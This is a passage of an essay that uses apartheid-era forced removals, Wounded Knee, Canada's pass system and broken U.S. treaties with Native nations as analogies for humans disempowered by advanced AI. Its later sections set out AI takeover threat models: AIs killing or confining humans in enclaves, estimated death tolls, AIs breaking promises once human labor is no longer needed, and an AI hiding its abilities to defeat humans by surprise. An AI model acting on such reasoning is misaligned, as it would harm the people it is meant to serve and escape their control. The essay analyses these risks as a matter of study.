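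Historians have since objected that this account gives employers too much control and Africans too little. William Beinart found that some chiefs sent young men to work before colonial rule reached them, so they could buy guns to defend their kingdoms. Families tried to make sure the men returned. On this view, migrant labor began as a compromise with African societies that the state was too weak to transform. Belinda Bozzoli adds that migrant labor depended on men's power to keep women at home on the land. Deborah Posel shows that apartheid officials had no single plan, often gave way to African resistance, and never fully controlled where people moved.

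Employers also disagreed among themselves. The mines sold gold abroad and wanted low wages above all, but manufacturers needed skilled workers and local customers, and the system kept both scarce. The mines recruited up to half their workers from other countries, so they did not depend on South Africa's reserves alone.

The people who lived in the reserves had also fought to keep them. This weakens the conclusion that the reserves survived because employers needed them, but it does not refute Wolpe's arithmetic.

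### The surplus people

According to South African History Online, farmers began to replace workers with machines on a large scale during and after the Second World War. Until then, many African families had been labor tenants, who worked for a white farmer about six months a year in return for land to graze animals and plant crops. From the 1960s the government abolished labor tenancy district by district, and in 1979 it outlawed what was left. Official labor boards made farmers dismiss workers they did not immediately need. Dismissed workers lost their houses along with their jobs, and those who stayed on the farm became illegal squatters.

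Machines have pushed people off farms in many countries. But in South Africa, the pass laws kept these people from looking for work in town, according to Overcoming Apartheid's *Forced Removals*. The government sent them to the homelands, often to places with no jobs. A 1967 government circular called such people "superfluous to the labor market". *A Survey of Race Relations, 1967* records that the ruling party still held that year that Africans were in white areas "only for the work they perform".

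The usual estimate is that the government moved 3.5 million people in about two decades. It comes from the Surplus People Project, which questioned households in 1980 and 1981, some of which officials had already moved and some of which were under threat. Platzky and Walker (2016), in *Surplus People Project Survey 1980-1981*, provide its questionnaires and its five-volume report. Haysom and Armstrong give the project's four largest categories, for 1960 to 1982:

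| Type of removal | People moved |
|---|---|
| From white-owned farms | 1,129,000 |
| From African-owned land in "white" areas, and to tidy homeland borders | 614,000 |
| From towns | 730,000 |
| Under the Group Areas Act, which segregated cities | 834,000 |
| **Sum of the four** | **3,307,000** |

The other 200,000 or so presumably come from smaller categories, such as clearances for dams. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid's abuses after it ended, also puts the total at 3.5 million or more. So does *Contextualising Apartheid at the End of Empire*, which adds that at least a million people went to makeshift townships in the homelands. Both sources probably repeat the project's total and are not separate counts.

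The name "surplus people" fits only some of those removed. The Group Areas removals were mainly about segregation, and many of the Indian and mixed-race families affected had jobs and businesses. The African landowners in the second row had land that the government wanted to be white. People in the third row often kept their jobs and commuted from across a homeland border. Daily buses from the KwaNdebele homeland to the Pretoria area rose from 2 in 1979 to 263 in 1984. The farm removals, about a third of the total, are the clearest case of people losing their homes because nobody needed their work.

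Colin Murray, in a chapter of Beinart and Dubow's collection, follows one such family. In October 1979 a white farmer evicted them and seventeen other families with a day's notice. The family ended up at Onverwacht, a settlement on what had recently been bare grassland. They had no food or money. The father, who had driven a tractor, still had no regular work seven years later. His wife bought sheep on credit from a butcher and sold the meat around the settlement, where perhaps half a million people lived by then.

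The homelands also allowed the government to stop paying for these people. Once a homeland became nominally independent, it was officially responsible for its residents' welfare. Haysom and Armstrong report that by 1984, eight million Black South Africans had become foreigners in their own country this way.

Businesses hardly objected to the removals. Mare points out in *Population Removals* that moving so many people ought to have disrupted production, and that companies would then have complained, as they did loudly about taxes and skill shortages. They didn't, so Mare concludes that most of the people moved were surplus to employers' needs.

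### What workers could withhold

Africans whom employers still needed had more power. In 1972 Wolpe thought the state had effectively prevented a union movement strong enough to raise wages. But in January 1973, workers at a brick factory in Durban went on strike. Within three months tens of thousands of others in the city had stopped work too, including textile workers and municipal laborers, and many of them won raises. Most of the strikes were illegal, but jailing or replacing so many workers would have shut down much of the city's industry.

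Independent Black unions grew out of these strikes. P. W. Botha, who became prime minister in 1978, legalized them and tried to win over the settled Black workers in the cities. In 1994 the country held its first democratic election. Labor was only one cause. The 1976 uprising in Soweto, international sanctions and the end of white rule in neighboring countries all put pressure on the government, and white people were a shrinking minority. But strikes let people without a vote put pressure on the government and employers week after week, and a family at Onverwacht with no job had no way to do that.

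White workers' votes could protect them even when African workers would have done many of their jobs for less. Mhlongo's *Black Workers Strikes in South Africa* describes how parliament responded to this competition in the 1950s by reserving certain skilled and semi-skilled occupations for white people. Mare notes that when the government's redrawn boundaries required white people to move, it paid them well, and their votes stopped a few removals. However, a vote does not guarantee anyone a place on a farm. Wegerif's *Evictions from farms* (2005) found that eleven years after the first democratic election, farmers were still evicting some of the three million Black people who lived on their land, almost all of whom were poor.

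Native Americans could gain much less by withholding their labor. Settlers in North America mainly wanted land, and Beinart and Dubow note that colonies in the Americas drew most of their workers from imported slaves and immigrants. When Congress threatened in 1876 to stop feeding the Sioux, no industry would have closed if the Sioux had refused to work. Because settlers did not depend on their labor, most Native nations were spared a system like the South African mines, but few powerful people lost anything when those nations suffered.

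The homelands disappeared in 1994, when their residents regained citizenship in a country where Africans were the majority. American reservations still exist, in a country where Native people are a small minority. This difference in numbers mattered at least as much as the difference in demand for their labor. Humans facing advanced AI might have neither needed labor nor greater numbers, since AI systems could do the work and, as *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out, could easily make any number of copies of themselves.

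### An economy that can do without people

A government that depends on its citizens' work has a practical reason to provide schools and hospitals, because they produce better workers, who pay more tax. The "intelligence curse" is the argument that this reason would disappear if AI did the work. Rulers could then neglect people without disliking them, because spending on them would no longer pay for itself. The term comes from the "resource curse", the neglect of citizens that can set in when a state lives on oil money.

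Some critics reply that this economic pressure works too slowly to be the main danger. They argue that humans could lose control of their governments to an AI-assisted coup or a flood of AI propaganda long before neglect sets in, and that preventing a coup requires different policies from protecting jobs. Defenders of the argument answer that both kinds of takeover become easier once nobody needs human workers, because a general strike can no longer stop them. They also think the pressure can build up unnoticed and then take effect suddenly in a crisis, or sooner if rulers anticipate the change.

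In South Africa, the mass removals began about fifteen years after the postwar spread of farm machinery. That is slower than a coup, but still within one working life. The stronger objection is that neglect isn't inevitable. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Rich countries also support millions of pensioners who no longer work. But pensioners can vote, and the taxes that support them come largely from workers. Nobody has yet seen whether voters keep their power in a country where hardly anyone's labor is needed.

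AI is already doing some of this work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects that clients paid for at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, run at high effort, reached 41.3 percent.

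The index covers self-contained projects that a person can do on a computer, and leaves out physical work and most of a long-term job, such as dealing with colleagues. A client would also have to find out which results were good. The 41 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that AI can replace 41 percent of workers, but workers can lose bargaining power before they lose their jobs. Suppose a designer charges 100 for a project and an AI system can do it equally well for 120. The designer keeps the work but can't charge more than 120, and if the system's price drops to 60, the designer must match it or find other work. The strikers in Durban won raises because their employers had no such alternative.

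### Living on someone else's decision

A government could replace lost wages with payments, and people might then be richer than before. In Wolpe's formula, *W* would fall to zero and *R* would rise to cover everything. But *R* would then be a payment that someone else could stop, rather than crops a family grew for itself.

The difference is autonomy, which here means being able to survive and carry on with your plans even if others turn against you. Income figures don't measure autonomy because they show how people are doing while everyone cooperates. Political power often depends on what would happen if cooperation broke down. A family that buys all its food can be better off in every normal year than a family with good land, yet still have to take a bad job offer that the family with land could turn down.

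Each step towards dependence can be sensible on its own. A country that buys cheap imports gains from every purchase, but may discover only in a war that it can no longer make what its army needs. People who hand their work to AI systems could likewise save money at every step while gradually losing the skills and equipment they would need to manage alone. Some economists would reasonably reply that mutual dependence keeps the peace because both sides would lose from a break. But this protects people only while the other side needs them, and full automation would end that need.

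South Africa's reserves had already lost their autonomy by the time farmers were getting rid of workers, and the land could not support the people sent back to it. But autonomy is not always enough. The Sioux could feed themselves as long as they had buffalo and horses, and the army still defeated them. Autonomy probably helps most when the stronger party would rather bargain than fight.

### Too useless to exploit

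*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that it would be good for people to be useless to a superintelligence, because it would then have no reason to mistreat them to get their work. The essay contrasts this with factory-farmed animals, which suffer because people want something from them. It assumes that a superintelligence would care slightly about humans, much as people would probably care enough about a civilization of intelligent octopuses not to let it die out if saving it were cheap and safe.

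The removals support this up to a point, since nobody moved people to Onverwacht to get work out of them. Yet the people moved there were worse off than many exploited workers, and they spent years trying to get back into jobs that paid very little. The government had other reasons to move them. It wanted some of their land for white owners, did not want to pay for their welfare, and, according to Mare, feared unrest among the unemployed in the cities.

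A defender of the essay could say that the South African government did not meet the essay's conditions, since it cared little for these people and lacked technology that could make them comfortable for almost nothing. But there were obstacles besides expense. In the 1950s a government commission proposed spending £104 million over ten years to rebuild the reserves and establish a class of full-time African farmers. Wolpe suggests that the government turned the plan down because it would have driven more landless people into the towns, and because successful African farmers might have competed with white ones and become a political threat. If he is right, the government held back partly because helping would have made Africans stronger, and better technology would not remove that reason.

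The essay answers that a superintelligence could have such a large advantage that even prosperous humans would pose no danger to it. That may eventually be true, but the essay accepts that serious harm could come earlier, while AI systems are powerful but not yet secure. South Africa's white government was never secure in that sense, so the removals are better evidence about this earlier period than about the distant future.

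The government had planned to move about 1.8 million more people. Overcoming Apartheid reports that resistance to removals was widespread by the 1980s, and the government never carried out most of these plans. The people facing removal had little economic power of their own, but they belonged to a much larger movement that included miners and factory workers whose labor the country still needed. The first people to lose their jobs to AI could find similar allies, but only while other people's labor is still needed.

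## Would preserved humans be treated as a threat?

A government that has no use for a people's labor may still be afraid of them, even after defeating them. By 1890 the United States had more than 60 million people. The Sioux numbered about 25,000, lived on reservations and depended on the government for much of their food. That winter the government sent thousands of soldiers to their reservations, largely because of a religious dance.

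### The Ghost Dance

In the late 1880s a Paiute man in Nevada named Wovoka began teaching that the dead would soon return and the earth would become new. The ethnologist James Mooney's *The Ghost-dance religion and the Sioux outbreak of 1890* (1896) reproduces a letter containing Wovoka's instructions. He told followers that they "must not fight" and that they should work for white people, tell no lies and dance for several nights in a row.

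An Arapaho delegate wrote that letter down in August 1891, after the killings, so Wovoka might have softened his message by then. But Porcupine, a Cheyenne who had visited him in 1889, told an army officer in June 1890 that Wovoka forbade fighting and wanted whites and Indians to be one people. The War Department passed this statement to the Indian Office, so the government had a first-hand account of a peaceful doctrine five months before it sent troops.

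Other versions were more alarming. In one Paiute account, a flood would drown all the white people. Many Sioux dancers wore "ghost shirts" that they believed would stop bullets, although the southern Arapaho and Cheyenne refused to wear them because they considered the religion peaceful. In October 1890 a Sioux leader named Short Bull told a crowd that soldiers' guns would be harmless and the white race would soon be gone. Even in these versions, believers mainly had to dance and wait.

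The Sioux had more ordinary reasons for anger. In 1889 government commissioners pressed them to give up about half their remaining land and promised that signing would not affect their rations. Officials then cut the rations. At Pine Ridge, the largest Sioux agency, the yearly beef supply fell from 8.1 million pounds in 1886 to 4 million in 1889. Drought, measles and influenza followed. Mooney concluded that hunger and broken promises caused the trouble and that the dance was only a symptom. Nearly every tribe between the Missouri River and the Sierra Nevada had taken up the dance, but serious violence broke out only among the Sioux.

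### How the alarm spread

In June 1890, a rumor of a planned uprising reached Washington. According to the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, the agents in charge of the Sioux reservations replied that they had no good reason to expect trouble. In October, Daniel Royer, who knew nothing about the Sioux and had received the job as a political reward, took over at Pine Ridge. Within days he was suggesting military help, although an earlier agent, Valentine McGillycuddy, had run Pine Ridge for seven years with fifty Sioux police and no soldiers within 60 miles. The Sioux soon named Royer Young Man Afraid of Indians. General Nelson Miles visited and thought the excitement would die out by itself, but Royer kept asking for troops.

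On November 13, President Benjamin Harrison ordered the army to prevent an outbreak. Two days later Royer telegraphed that the Indians were dancing in the snow and were "wild and crazy".

Newspapers had been printing false reports of uprisings since the summer, according to *We Do Not Want the Gates Closed Between Us*. An informant told the *Chicago Tribune* that people in one Sioux camp read the papers and laughed at the alarm. Some newspapers counted 15,000 or more armed Sioux, but Mooney estimated that the whole nation had 6,000 to 7,000 warriors and found that hardly more than 700 were involved. Some people who spread the alarm stood to gain from it. William Hare, a missionary bishop, complained about supposed experts who wanted harsh treatment for the Sioux and owned town lots that would sell better if the Sioux were gone.

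### Wounded Knee

In September, a false rumor that soldiers were coming had made everyone near the Rosebud agency leave. When troops did reach the Pine Ridge and Rosebud reservations around November 20, about 1,800 men, women and children fled. The army eventually sent nearly half of its infantry and cavalry to the Sioux reservations, according to the Commissioner of Indian Affairs. About 3,000 Sioux gathered in the Bad Lands, rough country at the edge of Pine Ridge. On the way, some of them destroyed houses and seized government cattle, which made their flight look like the uprising the troops had been sent to prevent.

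At the Standing Rock reservation, the agent James McLaughlin had long experience with the Sioux and insisted he could manage without troops. But he had wanted since June to remove Sitting Bull, a leader from the war of 1876 who opposed the land sale and later took up the dance. On December 15, 43 Sioux police and volunteers went to arrest Sitting Bull at dawn. One of Sitting Bull's followers shot a police officer, the police shot Sitting Bull, and six police died in the fighting. Some of his people fled to a band led by Big Foot, which set out for Pine Ridge.

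The Seventh Cavalry, Custer's old regiment, intercepted the band on December 28. Big Foot raised a white flag and surrendered, and his people camped where the officers told them to, beside Wounded Knee Creek. The band numbered about 370, including some 250 women and children. The next morning 470 soldiers surrounded the camp, with four light cannon aimed at it, and searched the tents for weapons. They found about forty rifles, most of them old.

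According to Mooney, a medicine man urged the warriors to resist, and a young Sioux man then fired the first shot. DocsTeach, a teaching site of the U.S. National Archives, does not identify who fired it. The soldiers shot into the crowd at close range, and the cannon fired nearly fifty explosive shells a minute at the women and children by the tents. Soldiers then hunted down people who ran, leaving the bodies of women and children scattered over two miles. Mooney estimated that nearly 300 Sioux died. He defended the soldiers' first volley but called the slaughter of women and children "unnecessary and inexcusable".

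Before the massacre, the campaign had almost ended. The last large groups from the Bad Lands were five miles from the Pine Ridge agency, on their way to surrender. When they heard about the massacre, they turned back. Soon about 4,000 people were camped nearby, including more than a thousand warriors ready to fight, so the army had created a larger enemy than the one it came to suppress. By Mooney's account, the Sioux killed one civilian during the whole campaign and did no damage outside the reservation.

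### Canada's pass system

American officials also tried to stop the dance from spreading by limiting visits between tribes. When Porcupine traveled west in 1889, an agent in Idaho asked why he had no pass, and he said his own agent would not give him one. Letters were harder to stop. An army officer reported that many people on two reservations in present-day Oklahoma could read and write and were receiving letters from friends elsewhere, according to Native American Networks.

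Canada had already gone further. In the spring of 1885 the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, fought the government in what is now Saskatchewan. Some Cree and Assiniboine fought too, but most First Nations in the region stayed out. Hayter Reed, a senior Indian Affairs official, proposed requiring members of rebel bands to have a written pass to leave their reserves. Prime Minister John A. Macdonald wanted to include loyal bands too, though he conceded that the government could not punish anyone for leaving.

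No law authorized the passes, and the treaties had promised people the right to hunt and fish across the land they had ceded. Reed admitted that the policy had little legal support. Officials enforced it anyway by withholding rations, and police sent people back or arrested them for vagrancy. In 1893 the head of the mounted police told his officers to stop ordering people back because they had no legal power to do so. Indian agents kept requiring passes, in some places into the 1930s.

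The fighting in 1885 lasted about three months, but the passes continued for decades because they had gained other uses, such as keeping parents away from their children's boarding schools and stopping people from gathering for ceremonies.

### Why guardians overreact

Officials in both countries had poor information about the people they governed, and the harm from a mistake fell mostly on those people. Suppose an uprising would do the authorities 1,000 units of harm, a crackdown would do them 5, and they expect the crackdown to prevent the uprising. They will order it whenever they think the chance of an uprising is above 0.5 percent (5/1,000). If they also had to bear the 500 units of harm that the crackdown would do to the people they govern, they would order it only if they thought the chance was above 50.5 percent (505/1,000).

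The government also suffered in the 1890 crackdown, losing about $1.2 million and 49 lives by Mooney's estimate. In January 1891 Congress finally voted $100,000 for more beef, which would have been a cheap precaution a year earlier. The people who raised the alarm did not bear these losses, though Royer did lose his job. Miles relieved Colonel James Forsyth, who had commanded at Wounded Knee, but the War Department soon restored him.

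The calculation also assumes that a crackdown makes an uprising less likely. The soldiers' arrival made Sioux people flee, and officials took the flight as evidence that they had been right to send soldiers.

### What could powerless humans do to an AI?

Humans who had lost control of the economy and the army might still be able to build another superintelligence, which might be able to challenge the first. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives this as a reason for an indifferent AI to kill everyone. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill humans than to watch them indefinitely or protect everything it owns from whatever they build next.

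An AI that wanted humans alive but harmless could instead restrict what people in a human enclave would need to build a rival AI, including computing power, research and communication among skilled people. These limits would affect much of ordinary life, because hospitals and laboratories depend on computers and the mathematics behind AI has many other uses. Residents might have excellent housing and unlimited entertainment but be barred from much of science.

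The limits could also tighten over time. Suppose an enclave is allowed a thousandth of the computing power needed to build a dangerous AI, and better methods halve that requirement every year. After ten years the requirement would have fallen by a factor of 1,024, so the original allowance would be enough. The guardian would have to reduce the allowance or stop research into better methods. But how dangerous an AI is depends on how capable its opponents are. If the ruling AIs improved faster than anything humans could build, their lead would grow and they could loosen the limits.

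### Would the danger pass?

The danger to humans may be greatest in a middle period, when AIs could defeat humans but could not safely ignore them. Earlier, AIs would depend on people and could lose an open conflict. Much later, their lead might be so large that no human project could threaten them.

Christiano, replying to Soares, argues that killing humans for security makes most sense for weak AIs, which might have no other way to be sure that people were harmless. A moderately advanced civilization, he says, could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well under one in a billion. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what the person's own body uses.

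In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also predicts more deaths if the AIs are weaker. An AI that had seized most but not all power might kill people to keep it, and failed takeovers along the way could kill many more. Greenblatt thinks anywhere from almost nobody to most people could be killed for such reasons, with an average guess of about 25 percent in futures where industrial expansion does not cause extinction. But sparing people might help an AI that still needed human allies.

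Wounded Knee is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large enough lead brings safety. The Sioux posed no danger to the United States, but Royer and many nearby settlers thought they were in danger. A society can be secure as a whole and still have frightened members who can do harm. Similarly, if AIs competed with one another, each might worry that humans would help its rivals, and the middle period would then last as long as the competition. Canada's passes also suggest that restrictions on humans could long outlast any reason to kill them.

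A critic of Greenblatt's estimates doubts that a takeover would leave many survivors. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Defenses also tend to fail suddenly, as when an army protects civilians from a genocidal enemy until it collapses and the massacres begin. The critic compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. On this view, an AI takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50 percent, and any survivors might be a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions.

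The Sioux who took up arms after Wounded Knee are a counterexample to part of this argument. They fought several more skirmishes, surrendered in mid-January and mostly survived. But the army could accept their surrender because they could not become a serious military threat again. Humans who gave up their computers would still know how to build an AI. An AI without a secure lead might therefore distrust any surrender, so the critic's prediction is most plausible in the middle period.

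### Fear without panic

Suspicion would probably carry over to a world run by AIs. Humans could hide their plans, and even an honest human leader could not promise that nobody in the enclave would ever try to build a rival AI. Collective punishment could persist too, since it is easier to restrict everyone than to find the few who are dangerous. Macdonald, for example, extended the passes to bands that had stayed loyal. A superintelligence might be much better than Royer at telling who was harmless, but it would have little reason to make the effort if its mistakes did it no harm.

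It is less certain that an AI would act out of panic or revenge. Some of the soldiers at Wounded Knee were new recruits who had never been in battle, and they had just seen men beside them shot. An AI might have no equivalent of their fear or rage. The critic of Greenblatt's estimates warns against relying on this, because current AI systems often behave erratically when they defy people.

Something close to careerism could arise among AI systems that a ruling AI put in charge of humans. If the ruling AI judged these systems only by whether a rival ever appeared, they would have the same incentive Royer had to exaggerate the danger and ask for more control.

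Even a calm and well-informed guardian could do great harm. McLaughlin did not believe the Sioux were planning an uprising. He wanted to wait for cold weather before arresting Sitting Bull, and he used Sioux police because he thought soldiers might provoke a fight. The police still killed Sitting Bull during the arrest, and some of his followers fled to Big Foot's camp two weeks before Wounded Knee.

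## Could AI systems make promises to humans that hold?

Humans and AI systems that feared each other would both be safer with an agreement they could rely on. Humans could promise never to build a rival AI, and the AIs could promise to leave humans their land and computers. Each promise would have to be a credible commitment, meaning that breaking it would be impossible or would not benefit the side that made it. The United States made hundreds of written promises to Native nations, and few met that standard for long.

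### The treaties

Even when the U.S. government tried to keep its word, it sometimes failed. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* recounts that in the 1780s General Josiah Harmar evicted settlers from land that treaties guaranteed to Native nations, but more kept coming. By 1786 the Haudenosaunee, Cherokee, Shawnee and several other nations had formed an alliance in response. After 1812, according to Plains Humanities, a University of Nebraska website, the balance of population shifted toward the settlers, and Native nations rarely had any choice but to sell their land.

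The Senate ratified about 370 treaties with Native nations and left at least 45 others unratified, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Does the United States still make treaties with Indian tribes?*. The encyclopedia article *Indian Treaties and Congresses* puts the number of unratified treaties at more than 150. A Native nation could therefore sign a treaty and get nothing binding in return. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871 but agreed to honor the treaties already in force, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. Officials kept negotiating "agreements" with Native nations for another forty years, but Congress now governed those nations by passing laws.

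### Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock

The Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867 made the Kiowa and Comanche an unusually firm promise that no later treaty could take any of their shared reservation unless three-quarters of the adult men living there signed it. The Sioux had a similar guarantee for the Black Hills. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) recounts how Congress got around the promise to the Kiowa and Comanche.

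In October 1892 three federal commissioners collected 456 signatures on an agreement to break up the reservation, which some Apache shared by then. Each person would get a plot, and the government would pay $2 million for the rest, including about 2.15 million acres fit for farming or grazing. The government's agent on the reservation certified that there were 562 adult men, which made 456 signatures enough. The agreement also gave the agent a plot of land, though Congress later removed that clause.

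The tribes soon protested that the interpreters had misled them by promising $2.50 an acre when the text gave them about $1. A payment roll from early 1893 showed 639 men aged 21 or over, so the agreement was 23 signatures short, or 87 short if men aged 18 to 20 counted. The secretary of the interior reported the shortfall to the Senate in 1899. Congress enacted the agreement anyway in 1900, in a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho. Congress also changed the terms without asking the tribes, although one change helped them by setting aside 480,000 acres of shared pasture.

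Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued in 1901. The president opened the land to settlers that August, while the appeal was pending. In January 1903 the Court ruled against him. It did not decide whether the signatures were too few or fraudulent, holding that neither would matter because Congress could override a treaty with a Native nation by passing a law, as it could a treaty with a foreign country. The justices presumed that Congress had acted in "perfect good faith", described the sale as "a mere change in the form of investment", and told the tribes to take any complaint to Congress.

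The Kiowa could not answer a broken treaty with tariffs or an army, as a foreign country could, and the Court gave their dependence on the government as a reason for ruling against them. It also worried that the three-quarters rule would leave Congress powerless in "a possible emergency" if the tribes refused to sell, an objection any ruler could raise to any promise that limited its power.

Kiowa landholdings fell by more than 90 percent between 1887 and 1934, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025). The ruling removed the main legal obstacle to that loss but did not cause all of it, since Congress was breaking up reservations across the country.

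### Harsher terms

The political scientist Arthur Spirling used the wording of the treaties to test whether the 1871 reform had changed their terms. He collected about 600 texts from 1784 to 1911 and measured by computer how similar their language was (Spirling 2014, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*). Guided by typical examples from the historical literature, he placed the treaties on a scale from less to more harsh and followed the average over time. Harshness means how much land and other resources a treaty took, according to the abstract of the full study, *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012).

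The sample contains more texts than there are ratified treaties, probably because it includes unratified treaties and the later agreements. *Indian Treaties and Congresses* counts at least 367 ratified treaties, more than 150 unratified ones and close to 75 agreements, or about 590 in total.

Spirling found that terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger, and that the reform of 1871 changed little. He concludes that when one side has overwhelming power, specific institutions make little difference to what the weaker side gets.

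Settler numbers and demand for land grew along with the country's power, so the timing alone cannot separate these causes. The scale also measures what the treaties took but not whether the government delivered what it promised in return. The reform changed only which American politicians approved the deals. It gave Native nations no new way to enforce them, so it is weak evidence about institutions that would give the weaker party that power.

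### Why a rising power cannot bind itself

A promise from a side that is getting stronger can be worthless even if that side is sincere. Fearon calls this a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Powell shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that it underlies several kinds of war.

Suppose two countries share an income of 100 a year, and a war between them would permanently destroy a tenth of it. One country is in decline. If it fought today, it would have a 60 percent chance of winning all the remaining income, so fighting is worth an average of 54 a year to it and 36 to its rival. Both would prefer a peaceful split of 58 for the declining country and 42 for the rival.

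Next year, however, the declining country's chance of winning will fall to 30 percent. Fighting will then be worth 63 a year to the rival, which will no longer accept 42, so the declining country can expect at most 37 a year from then on. If it cares enough about the future, it does better to attack now, for an average of 54 a year, even if the rival offers it the whole 100 this year.

The declining country in this example attacks because its rival cannot promise today that it will settle for 42 next year, even though neither country is lying or mistaken about the other. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Powell lists several reasons a party might be unable to make such a promise. One is that no Congress can bind the next, which was also the Kiowa's difficulty.

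Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is large and fast. In the example, a very patient country would fight over a sudden drop of more than about 11 percentage points in its chance of winning. After a smaller drop, it would accept somewhat worse terms. Native nations lost power over decades, which may help explain why many signed one treaty after another, although fraud and hunger also played a part.

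In a future with advanced AI, humans would be the side losing power. They would have the most reason to shut AI systems down just before losing the ability to do so, and a friendly AI might have no way to reassure them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems create a similar danger between countries, making war more likely in the period before one of them develops superintelligence.

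### How large a promise can be

A ruler may keep a promise without any court to enforce it, as long as keeping it pays. Let *b* be the yearly benefit of keeping the promise and *G* the one-time gain from breaking it. Let *δ* be the weight the ruler gives to next year compared with this one. Keeping the promise forever is worth *b* + *δb* + *δ*²*b* + …, which adds up to *b*/(1 − *δ*). The ruler will therefore keep the promise if

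*b*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *G*.

With *δ* = 0.95, a yearly benefit is worth 20 times its annual value in total. If peace with humans is worth 1 a year to an AI economy, humans can rely on a promise as long as the AIs would gain no more than 20 by breaking it. If peace is worth only 0.01 a year, the limit is 0.2. If the AIs were more patient, with *δ* = 0.99, these limits would rise to 100 and 1.

The benefit may change over time, however. The condition can also be written as *b* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*G*, which means that the ruler keeps the promise for another year if that year's benefit at least equals what it loses by delaying the gain. Suppose *G* is 10 and *δ* is 0.95, so the ruler loses 0.5 by waiting a year. If *b* starts at 1, above that loss, but falls by a fifth each year, as it might while AIs were taking over human work, it will be 0.51 after three years and 0.41 after four, when the AIs will break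 the promise. Humans who worked this out in advance would have less reason to cooperate before then.

Benefits of peace should count towards *b* only if AIs would lose them by killing humans, because other benefits cannot protect humans. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting every day does not make them safer, because whoever is killed cannot retaliate. AIs at peace with humans would similarly benefit from not having to fight them, but they would also have that benefit if they killed everyone.

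AI systems that broke their promises to humans might lose the trust of others. Guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that when the United States expelled the Cherokee despite its treaties with them, other Native nations took its offers less seriously, and the wars that followed were worse. If so, breaking its word hurt the government, but it went ahead anyway. AIs would have less reason to worry about their reputation if they were bargaining with humanity as a whole, since there would be no other human groups to bargain with later.

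### What AIs could do that governments could not

An AI system might be able to show others how it will behave, because its behavior depends on software that they could read. Suppose two programs will deal with each other once, and each could gain by cheating, whatever the other does. A programmer could write a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. Two copies of this program will cooperate. If either owner secretly substitutes a program that always cheats, the code will no longer match, and the original program will cheat too. Neither owner gains by switching, so both can trust the deal without a court or future dealings to enforce it.

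Humans have no code to show, so they would need a one-sided version, in which they inspected an AI and confirmed that it would keep its promise as long as they kept theirs. This is much harder with a neural network than with a short program, because a network's behavior comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted, rather than from written rules that an inspector could look up. Guive points out that such networks are opaque even to themselves and thinks that sharing weights would help only somewhat. Humans would also need to know that the weights they had examined were the ones running, even though the AI might control the computers.

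Guive finds "treaty bots" the most intriguing possibility. These are AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. Two governments that distrusted each other could each check the bot's design and then rely on the bot instead of on each other.

One party could hide a flaw in a treaty bot while helping to build it, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to find the flaw. The Kiowa were in a similar position in 1892, when they depended on interpreters to tell them what the agreement said. Humans who could not understand the bot's design would have to ask other AIs to explain it, and might have no way to tell whether those AIs were on their side. Humans would be safer if they could test the bot themselves, or if they could consult several AIs that could not coordinate on a false answer.

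The bot would also need enough power to stop the AIs from breaking the agreement, but then humans would depend on the bot's good behavior instead of the other AIs'. If it could only watch and report, someone else would have to act on its reports.

AIs might instead make a promise hard to remove, for example by training each new generation to keep it and pass it on. The three-quarters rule in the Medicine Lodge treaty was a similar attempt, but it failed because Congress kept the power to override it. Whoever could retrain or replace the AIs would have the same power over their promises. A design that nobody could change would avoid this problem, but it would also preserve any mistake in the original wording. The AIs might also refuse such a design for the reason the Court gave in 1903, that an emergency might arise.

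Fearon suggests another solution, in which the rising side gives up some of its new strength. In earlier centuries, a European state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, so that they would have less reason to attack it. AIs could leave humans in control of something the AIs need, such as the factories that make their chips. This would keep *b* high only until the AIs built their own factories, so they would also have to promise not to build any.

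All of these methods would be easiest to set up while humans could still understand the systems and refuse a bad deal, but humans might also see the least need for a treaty then.

### Settling instead of fighting

Some people expect that even an AI whose aims conflicted with humanity's would rather negotiate than fight, since war destroys things the two sides could have shared. They argue that rational parties go to war because they misjudge each other's strength, cannot trust each other's promises, or both want something they cannot divide. They see little reason to think any of these problems would lead to war between humans and AIs.

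The last of the three looks like a minor problem. Powell argues that even an indivisible prize need not cause a war, because the two sides could draw lots for it, with the same odds they would have in battle and none of the destruction. If they fight anyway, it is because they cannot trust the loser to accept the result.

Misjudgment might be harder to avoid. An AI could demonstrate its abilities, but it might consider this too risky. Fearon gives the example of Japan in 1904, whose army was much better than Russia's leaders believed. The Russians would have had no reason to believe the Japanese if they had announced this, and explaining how they planned to win would have made victory less likely. An AI that knew of an unexpected way to defeat humans would have the same reasons to keep it secret.

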